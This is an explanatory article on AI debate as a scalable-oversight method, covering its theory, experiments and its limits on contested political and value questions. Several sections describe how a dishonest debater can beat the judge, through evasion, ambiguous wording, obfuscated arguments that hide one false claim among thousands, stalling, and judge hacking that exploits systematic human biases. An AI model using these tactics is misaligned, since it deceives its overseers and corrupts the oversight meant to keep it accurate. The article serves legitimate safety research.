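# Does AI debate favour the truth on contested political and value questions?

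## What is AI debate, and what advantage is the truth supposed to have in it?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of research on scalable oversight, which studies how weaker supervisors can check the work of more capable systems. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading protocol in that field.

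Such a method is needed because of how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people favour answers that are long, persuasive or in agreement with their own views. A model can therefore raise its score without becoming more accurate.

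The problem gets worse as the supervised system gets better. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Irving and colleagues argue that in still harder tasks, the supervisor cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the explanation may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of a system coordinating a large set of industrial robots. Irving also said in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that a model may base its answer on a search through the whole internet. The full account of its reasons would then be enormous, so somebody would have to pick out the small part worth checking.

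In debate, a rival AI system has the job of finding mistakes. Because it gains by exposing them, it has an incentive to look for them and to explain them in a way the judge can follow. OpenAI compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury that could not have done the experts' work itself.

### A debate about a photograph

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give a short example in which people take the place of AI debaters and argue about whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. The photograph shows a puppy with long floppy ears and some bricks in the background. Both debaters can see it, but the judge cannot. The debaters may draw rectangles to show where something is in the picture, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only information in the game that cannot be a lie. The experimenters have no debaters who think better than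 the judge, so they hide the picture from the judge to give the debaters more knowledge instead.

Red, who argues for the dog, marks a rectangle and says it contains a long, floppy ear. Blue, who argues for the cat, marks part of the same ear and calls it a pointed cat's ear. So far the judge has only two conflicting claims and no way to choose between them.

Red then grants that the shape looks like an ear sloping to the right, but argues that if it were one, part of the head would have to be in a certain spot, and that spot shows brick. Blue replies that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks, which commits Blue to a further claim about the picture. Red answers that an animal behind the bricks would leave a visible edge, marks a rectangle where the edge would have to run, and says that the rectangle is all one colour. Blue resigns, and Red wins without the judge having seen the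 photograph.

Nobody had to reveal a pixel, but the possibility mattered because the dispute had narrowed from "dog or cat" to the colour of one small patch, which a single pixel could have tested. Irving and colleagues observe that in a similar game, a debater who hears a false claim about a pixel and does not reveal a pixel to disprove it has in effect admitted that the claim is true. Debate is useless when the judge can check nothing, as when two debaters argue about a coin toss that the judge never sees.

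In the general protocol, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the other debater loses. The judge can simply be told to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing". In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer instead, so that they can test whether lies lose.

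Other details vary between studies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has both debaters write at the same time in each round, because speaking second can be an advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has one system propose an answer and the other decide whether to object. Irving said in the AXRP interview that keeping the judge silent until the end had been the wrong design, because judges need to ask questions and to say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood.

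### The central claim

The whole proposal depends on the 2018 paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This can hold even if lies are easy to tell and a judge working alone is very bad at spotting them. It means that, of two equally able debaters, the one defending a false answer has the harder job. Blue had to invent something new at each turn and make it fit everything already said, while Red only had to find one inconsistency.

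If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues expect that at the game's equilibria, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Their original rules also required the judge to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, note that this rule and the claim together imply that the best debaters would never lie. They relaxed the rule in their own experiments.

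The 2018 paper offers a mathematical analogy in support of the claim, but says that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. It might hold for photographs but not for tax policy, or for patient judges but not for hurried ones. The outcome depends on the judge, so truthful arguments need a systematic advantage in persuading that judge, a condition stated in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). A debater may identify exactly what is wrong with a lie and still lose if the judge does not recognise the flaw.

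### Measuring the advantage

The truth advantage is how much more likely a debater is to win when defending the correct answer than when defending an incorrect one, at equal skill. AI debaters are easy to match in skill, since the same model can play both sides. If the judge must choose between one right and one wrong answer, and picks the right one in a share *a* of debates, the honest side wins *a* of the time and the dishonest side 1 − *a*, so the truth advantage is 2*a* − 1. For example, the truth advantage is 50 percentage points if the judge is right three times in four, and zero if the judge tosses a coin.

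Researchers seldom report the truth advantage directly. One common approach is to compare the judge's accuracy before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues ask each judge to pick one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after seeing the debate. Among human judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This comparison separates what the debate added from what the judges already knew, which the final win rate can't do. If the judges had started at 57.6% and stayed there, the truth advantage would still have been about 15 points, even though the debate hadn't made them more accurate.

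Another approach compares debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If judges do better under debate, having an opponent seems to help. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider this baseline too easy to beat, since hearing both sides every time ought to be better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

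Open consultancy avoids this problem by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is why Elasky and colleagues use it. But it introduces a different distortion. Current models mostly choose the right answer, so a judge could score very well by believing the consultant blindly, without providing any oversight. On a sample of school mathematics problems, one model that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested chose the right answer more than 90% of the time.

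Their alternative measure, the agent score difference, compares how well a system does when it argues for the true answer with how well it does when it argues for the false one. It is log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>, where *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. A score of zero means that the system does equally well by lying and by being honest, and a negative score means that it does better by lying. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so the measure moves together with accuracy. Under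 other protocols, the two need not move together.

An invented example shows the difference. A judge working alone answers 55 of 100 questions correctly. The judge then gets an adviser, who argues for the correct answer on 90 of them. The judge sides with the adviser 80% of the time when the adviser is right and 78% of the time when the adviser is wrong. The judge now gets 72 of the 90 right, plus about 2 of the other 10, for a total of 74. Accuracy has risen by 19 points, but the adviser persuades the judge only two percentage points more often when right than when wrong, and the agent score difference is about 0.03. Nearly all of the gain comes from the adviser usually being right. If the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and the judge behaved as before, accuracy would fall to 51%. Accuracy can rise for the same reason in a debate where the debaters choose their own answers.

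### An aid to readers, or a way to train models

Which number matters depends on how the debate is used. When someone reads a debate to help them decide on a question, accuracy is the number that matters, and a rise from 55 to 74 is a real improvement as long as the adviser keeps behaving the same way.

Irving and colleagues mainly intended debate as a training method, in which the judge's verdict sets the debaters' reward. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use this method on mathematics problems. One model plays both a solver and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model, which does not change during training, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75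 and the critic 0.25, and training adjusts the model towards the responses that received higher rewards. In the debate runs, the researchers use the known answers only to check how well the training worked. They intend the method for tasks that have no answer key, including subjective value judgements.

The two-point gap in the invented case would be alarming in training, because it gives the model almost no incentive to be right. Any trick that lifts the wrong answer from 78% to 82% reverses the incentive, and repeated training amounts to a search for such tricks. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's predictable errors. Some errors also do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues explain that rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

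### Settled facts, contested facts and values

All these measures need ground truth, an answer established independently of the debate. Anyone who looks at the photograph can confirm whether it shows a dog. Experiments on debate rely heavily on questions with settled answers like this. Liu and colleagues have debaters accuse rival suspects in detective stories with known culprits. Carro and colleagues use obscure questions about science and technology, including the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges may not know the answers, but that doesn't make the questions contested.

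A contested factual question also has a correct answer, but people disagree about it, often along political lines. One example is whether a particular rise in the minimum wage left employment in the region that adopted it lower than it would otherwise have been. The evidence may be hard to interpret, and many judges will hold a view before they see any of it. The truth advantage is well defined for such questions, but it is hard to measure because the experimenters have to defend their answer key against people who reject it.

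Even if everyone agrees on the number of jobs lost, they can disagree about whether it is fair to raise the pay of many workers if some others lose their work. This is a value question. It has no independent answer key, and philosophers dispute whether it has a correct answer at all, so the definition of truth advantage can't be applied until somebody supplies a substitute for "correct". Irving and Askell consider one candidate, the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in seeing their own biases. They expect individuals and cultures to still disagree under those conditions.

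Most political questions mix contested facts with values. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage, for example, depends on both the effect on jobs and what is fair. A debater can be right about jobs but lose on fairness, or win on fairness because the judge鈥檚 attention never reached a false claim about jobs. It is impossible to tell which happened from the verdict alone. Irving and colleagues recognised this difficulty from the start. They wrote that someone could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still be sceptical about complex moral questions, where the judge may start with the wrong moral sentiment and refuse to change it. OpenAI therefore asked for tests on value-laden questions, with judges whose biases come into play.

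## Why would a lie be harder to defend than to refute?

The theoretical case for debate starts from the way large claims depend on smaller ones. If a debater supports a false conclusion with smaller claims that would together prove it, at least one of those claims must be false, and the opponent wins by finding it.

### From a large dispute to a small one

In an invented example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether a region's restaurants lost at least 500 jobs in the year after it raised its minimum wage. Alice says they lost 600, and Bob says they lost fewer than 500. Each of the region's nine towns has payroll records, but the judge only has time to open one town's. Alice's full argument would have three levels: the region, its three areas, and the three towns in each area.

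| Area | Jobs lost, according to Alice | Her figures for its three towns |
|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 90, 60, 50 |
| Centre | 150 | 70, 50, 30 |
| South | 250 | 190, 40, 20 |

Eight of the nine town figures are correct. The 190 in the South is false, because that town's restaurants lost 40 jobs. The true total is therefore 450, and Bob is right.

Alice begins with her figures for the three areas. The judge can see that they add up to 600 but can't tell whether they are true. Bob says that the figure for the South is false, so the debaters leave the North and the Centre aside. Alice now has to divide the South's 250 jobs among its towns, and Bob disputes her figure of 190 for one town. The judge opens that town's records, finds 40 jobs and rules against Alice.

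Alice could have put the 150 invented jobs in a different figure, but at least one of her figures had to be false. If she had given correct figures for the three areas, they would have added up to 450 and she would have lost the argument at once. If she had given a false figure for an area and then correct figures for its towns, the towns' figures would not have added up to the area's. If her total had been true, Bob would have had no error to point to, because any record he chose would have confirmed her figure.

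With nine towns, the judge could almost have checked everything. But each further split triples the number of records and adds only one more choice for Bob. After ten splits there would be 59,049 records, and the judge would still open only one. Irving and colleagues describe a debate as a single path through the tree of all possible arguments. The whole tree is the reason for the answer, but a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest of it.

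"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the recommendations would pick Bali, and one who also heard Alice's objection but not Bob's reply would pick Alaska. The debate should therefore continue until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up her claim that Alaska is better than Bali.

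The method also asks judges to follow an unfamiliar rule, that refuting one point is enough even if the opponent's other points stand. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one. The rule follows from the addition in the restaurant example, but it doesn't follow when someone combines several weak pieces of evidence into a strong argument, as people usually do in politics. For such arguments, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated it.

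Bob also had to know which figure was false. If neither he nor the judge can feasibly find the error, Alice has made what researchers call an obfuscated argument, and the reasoning above no longer protects the judge.

### What the complexity theorem shows

Irving and colleagues state the idea mathematically by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as the practical ones. Irving and colleagues then work out how much harder a question *H* can settle as debaters give it more help.

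Alone, *H* can settle the questions in the class P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. With one adviser who proposes a solution *x*, it can settle the questions in NP, where a solution may be very hard to find but is easy to check. The answer is yes if some *x* makes *H* accept, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). Adding an opponent who replies with *y* extends this condition to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), so Alice wins only if she can find a statement that *H* accepts whatever Bob replies.

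Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to write every such problem as a formula that alternates in this way. Alice makes the choices for "there is" and Bob makes them for "for every". Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false.

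Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge may have to do on a very large problem. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers below 2<sup>100</sup>, far too many to test one by one. Alice states how many of them are prime and how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way. After about a hundred splits, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime.

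Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also allows the mathematician to pick a judge to suit the problem, whereas the people who judge real debates come with whatever abilities and opinions they have. Irving and colleagues conclude more modestly that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can settle in practice. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

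### An experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment in which two programs argue about which digit a picture shows. The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge is a neural network that sees only a few of the pixels. Irving and colleagues trained it beforehand on random pixels from the written strokes. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six such pixels and 48.2% from four.

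Both programs see the whole picture. One claims the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels to the judge, which favours whichever of the two digits it finds more likely. The programs need no training, because they choose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. For every picture, the researchers ran the debate with each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

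| How the judge decides | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, from random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| After a debate, liar not committed to a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| After a debate, liar committed to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The first and last rows are a fairer comparison than they may seem. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but the honest program had to beat all nine lies, just as the right digit must beat nine others when the judge works alone. With six pixels, the truth advantage was about 78 percentage points, even against the best available lie.

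That advantage falls to about 49 points if the liar doesn't have to commit to one answer. With four pixels it falls further, from about 70 points to 19. In the restaurant dispute, Alice would have gained in the same way if she could have revised her figure for the South after Bob attacked it. A false claim is vulnerable because its defender has to say something definite before the opponent chooses where to look.

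The lies also succeeded mostly on particular digits. The judge was easily persuaded that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules allowed the programs to show only pixels from the written strokes. The simplest proof that a digit isn't an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the honest program wasn't allowed to show one.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the general one that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Every pixel was genuine, so the dishonest program could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. The judge had no preference for any digit, and there was no verbal argument to follow.

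### An honest debater with a limited budget

Unlike a debater with unlimited computing power, a real one can't search for every flaw. The original theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that honesty wins only with more computing power than any real debater could have. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) try to rule this out. They require that the honest debater use little more computation than solving the problem would take, and that the number of human judgements stay constant however large the problem gets. They place no limit on the dishonest debater's computing power.

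Their model treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. A procedure written in ordinary language specifies which questions to ask it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The procedure is to collect the studies, discard those with clear flaws in their methods, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. People must judge whether a flaw is "clear", so carrying out the procedure by hand could take an enormous number of expert decisions.

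In the basic protocol, Alice writes out every step of the procedure as carried out, including her prediction of what a human would say wherever judgement is needed. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question, and rules for Alice if the step is right and for Bob if it is wrong.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice defend a lie. If her result is wrong, the written record must contain a wrong step, and she can't move that step once Bob has started reading. Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing his record with hers. If the procedure takes *T* steps, the honest side needs time on the order of *T* log *T*, which is about 20 million for a million steps, up to a constant factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to drafting laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions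 of dollars. A human would read the same number of sentences however long the contract was.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* extends the protocol to an oracle whose answers vary, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Alice predicts a probability for each answer, Bob can challenge a probability, and the judge tests it by asking the question many times. Errors of about 1/*T* in the individual probabilities can still add up over *T* steps to a substantial change in the final result, so the paper adds a condition based on how far small changes in people's answers can move the outcome.

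A limitation that is harder to overcome is that *T* counts steps a human could judge. An AI system may reach its answer in a few steps that no human can follow, while an argument in steps a human could judge would be too long to write out. The companion post describes a remedy, which is to expand only the disputed step and repeat, as Alice and Bob did with the South. It also explains that the simple form of this remedy fails against obfuscated arguments.

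### How little the judge has to read

The three-step protocol suggests that a judge could ignore nearly all of what the debaters write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much the judge can safely ignore. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) the judge must read to reach the right verdict.

The main tool resembles cross-examination. Any procedure for judging a debate can be represented as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, then that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *m* gates this takes log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates, of which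 about 20 identify the disputed gate.

The judge therefore needs to read only a small number of bits for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, and that number grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the paper's estimate is around 20. The exact number depends on the circuit, but even one with a trillion gates would require only about 43. Judges can't manage with many fewer. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different places they might read, so a question that depends on all *n* bits of the input requires reading at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits.

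This result is encouraging about how little human attention debate might need, but checking a bit takes much less work than making a judgement. A judge can check one logic gate without understanding the argument, but may need an afternoon to check whether a study has a clear flaw. The result also again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem how the number of bits changes when the judge has to consult people about their values.

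### The verdict that a perfect debate would recover

All these protocols save the judge's time without improving the judge's individual answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) gives a model that distinguishes time saved from answer quality. The human oracle, *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, takes a question from the set *X* and returns a probability distribution over the answers in *Y*, because people's answers vary. A procedure *M* determines which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. *M*(*H*) is the result of carrying out *M* in full, with a human answering every question.

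That is impractical for a large problem. Irving describes debate as an accelerated evaluation of the large computation, in which the debaters choose which branch to follow so that the judge doesn't have to follow them all. If the protocol works, its verdict is *M*(*H*), the idealised verdict the judge would reach if able to examine every relevant sub-question. No theorem about debate establishes that this verdict is a good one.

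Suppose that under *M* the judge collects studies of the minimum-wage rise, asks careful readers which are sound, and accepts the majority result among those. There are 60 studies, and all are sound. Researchers correctly found no loss of jobs in 36 of them and found a loss in the other 24. The readers distrust findings of no loss and would wrongly reject 16 of the 36. Carrying out *M* in full then leaves 24 studies showing a loss and 20 showing none, so the idealised verdict is false.

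A perfect debate would reproduce this mistake. If Alice lists one of the 16 rejected studies as sound, Bob points to that line and the judge consults a reader, who says the study is flawed. Alice loses although she was right. In the mathematics, the "honest" debater is the one who carries out *M* correctly and predicts *H* correctly. Here that debater argues for the false answer, with all the advantages the theorems give an honest debater.

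Random mistakes would do less damage than shared ones. If readers rejected sound studies at random, putting each question to several of them would cancel out much of the error, but asking more readers would not remove a mistake they all share. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what would have to be true for debate to make a system safe, therefore lists "good human input" as a separate ingredient. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls systematic human error a major problem for the correctness of debate and includes it among the open questions it wants researchers to work on.

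The problem is mild when the last step is to read a payroll record or test whether a number is prime, since almost everyone will get it right, but it is much more serious when the last step is a political or moral judgement. However finely a debate splits the question of whether the higher wage was fair, a judge can't settle it by looking something up. If one group of judges thinks the wage was fair and another thinks it wasn't, the same procedure has two idealised verdicts, and even a faultless protocol could produce either one, depending on which judges were used.

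It is also hard to measure how often the small answers are wrong. In a reply to Irving, the commenter Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify an assumed error rate by experiment when many of the questions meant for the human oracle have no source of ground truth.

### When even an ideal judge goes wrong

A judge who makes no mistakes can also reach a false verdict if the debate ends too early. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a deliberately simple model. The world is a list of features, each with a value, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing features. They never lie about a value, because the judge could check it and punish them. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates perfectly on what the debaters reveal, but hears only *N* arguments from each side.

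Truth-telling wins if the answer depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

The simplest failure involves a claim that is true only if several conditions all hold. Suppose there are ten conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, and in fact they all do. Each debater has six turns. The honest debater uses them to show that six of the conditions hold, while the dishonest one talks about irrelevant features. The judge puts the chance that the other four also hold at (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%, and so confidently rejects a true claim. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

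Alice's claim about the restaurants also needed all nine town figures to be right. This wasn't a problem because she could assert all nine at once and leave Bob to name a false one. In the feature model, no debater can do that, and the judge infers nothing when the dishonest debater fails to produce a condition that doesn't hold. Defending a true claim with many parts therefore depends on a judge who treats the opponent's failure to name a false part as an admission that there isn't one.

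Two other kinds of question cause similar trouble. In the first, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins. In the second, a dishonest debater can keep raising far-fetched problems that each take at least one turn to answer, until the judge runs out of patience. Kovařík and Carey expect such failures to become more common if the judge is biased.

They also suggest that if swapping the order of speakers changes the result a great deal, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. In the digit experiment, the order mattered more when the honest program won less often. With four pixels and a liar who hadn't committed to a digit, the honest program won 51.0% of the time when it went first and 68.4% when it went second. When the liar had to commit, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

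The test can miss a failure that matters for political arguments, where people weigh separate points on each side. When the evidence is independent, the strengths of each piece add up (in the model, as logarithms of odds), and each debater does best to present the strongest pieces first. Suppose the false side has three arguments of strength 3 and the true side has twenty of strength 1. All the evidence together favours the truth by 20 to 9, but after three turns each, the judge has heard 9 for the false side and 3 for the true one. Swapping the order doesn't change this, so the test doesn't detect the failure. The true side needs at least ten turns to come out ahead.

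Debaters can use sampling to deal with a large body of evidence without going through all of it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half can, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. After ten picks, the chance is about 94%.

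Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single false entry would overturn her majority, but one random pick would find it only 2% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. With this rule, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents an earlier protocol for the same class of problems, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over many questions.

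Li and colleagues think the restriction is reasonable because an argument that combines many uncertain human judgements shouldn't fail if one of them is wrong. But it is a serious restriction for contested questions, where the evidence may be close. If 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, Alice is right but still loses unless she can find a more robust argument for the same answer.

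## What if nobody can find the flaw in an argument?

Bob beat Alice in the restaurant dispute because he knew which town's figure was false. An honest debater won't always know which claim is false. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics.

### The physics debates

*Writeup* describes work from the second half of 2019, when Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving looked for rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts who might be lying. One debater honestly defended the right answer, another defended a clearly worse one, and the judge had up to ten minutes to read the exchange and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

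The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same. The team preferred questions that the debaters understood thoroughly and that attentive judges often got wrong.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, but the debates stayed unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. They also broke the problem down in a misleading way, so that individually true claims led to the wrong answer.

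The team responded by giving the debates a fixed structure. Each debater made an argument consisting of a few short claims, the other objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one of the disputed claims. The verdict depended on the last and narrowest dispute. This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words.

In one of the team's illustrations, a debater says there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. She gets five up to 10 by adding three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one. She can escape both objections by waiting to hear which one her opponent raises before she settles on a meaning. The same thing happened in the physics debates with "the iceberg", which could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside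 it.

The team used cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack. If the copies always give the same meaning, the opponent knows which claim to dispute, and if they don't, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In the mathematical version, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team's rules for people relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the two debaters went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there.

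*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, describes several further repairs. One changes the scoring for claims that are only probable. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins with a score that is highest, on average, for debaters who state their real probabilities. Dishonest debaters could also stall by returning to the same question forever, so another repair deducts points from debaters when they choose where the debate goes next.

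These rules help an honest debater only if the debater knows where the mistake is, not just that there is one.

### One false claim in a thousand

Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 1,000 sub-claims all being true. One is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which, and the judge has time to check only ten. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 sub-claims to have an even chance.

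Splitting the argument doesn't help either. Each time Alice divides it in half, Bob has to guess which half contains the flaw. After ten splits only one claim is left, and the chance that Bob guessed right every time is about 1 in 1,000.

The argument's length is only part of the difficulty. Random checks give little protection because a single error can overturn the conclusion, just as an error about one paper can reverse a majority of 50 out of 99.

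Such arguments are fairly easy to construct. Barnes and Christiano suggest starting with a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false. To defend a false conclusion *F*, Alice picks such a claim, *A*, and asserts both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. The second assertion is false if *A* is true, and the first is false if *A* is false, so exactly one is wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. Alice can then split each assertion in a similar way, using new uncertain claims. Only one of the resulting claims is false however often she does this, and ten rounds produce 1,024 claims.

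The judge can't reject every argument like this, because sound arguments can look the same. Suppose all 1,000 of Alice's sub-claims are true and a dishonest Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge again sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who says it probably contains an error. If the judge checks ten sub-claims, all ten will be true if the argument is sound, but they will also all be true 99% of the time if it is flawed. A judge who initially thought the argument was as likely to be flawed as sound would still put the chance of a flaw at 49.7% after finding ten true sub-claims.

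The flawed argument nearly always wins if the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't show an error, but a judge who distrusts every long argument that depends on many claims will reject the sound one too. Barnes and Christiano found that honest answers to the physics puzzles also needed long arguments. In two examples, the first 30 or so claims covered less than half of the argument. The debaters' largest disagreement about any claim at the end of a branch was over whether it was certain or 96% likely, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

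### How Bob can be sure and still not know where

Barnes had this experience when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that both jets would travel equally far if friction were ignored, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was mistaken.

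The point about perpetual motion might persuade a judge. But the judge would then have to weigh one whole argument against another, which laypeople do badly in fields they don't understand. Splitting the argument was meant to spare them that task.

Barnes and Christiano give a simpler example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number so large that no known practical method can find its factors, although a quick test shows that it has some. Alice claims that it has no factors, because it has none below a certain number *X* and none above *X*. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which.

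They don't think this particular trick would work. Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so the judge can't infer anything from his failure to find the error. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign. An expert might sense that Alice was approaching a problem the wrong way, but that sense comes from experience with many other problems, and a lay judge can't check it. The judge also can't require Alice to argue the way she actually reasoned, because honest experts rely on shortcuts too, and they have to replace them with longer arguments that a layperson can follow.

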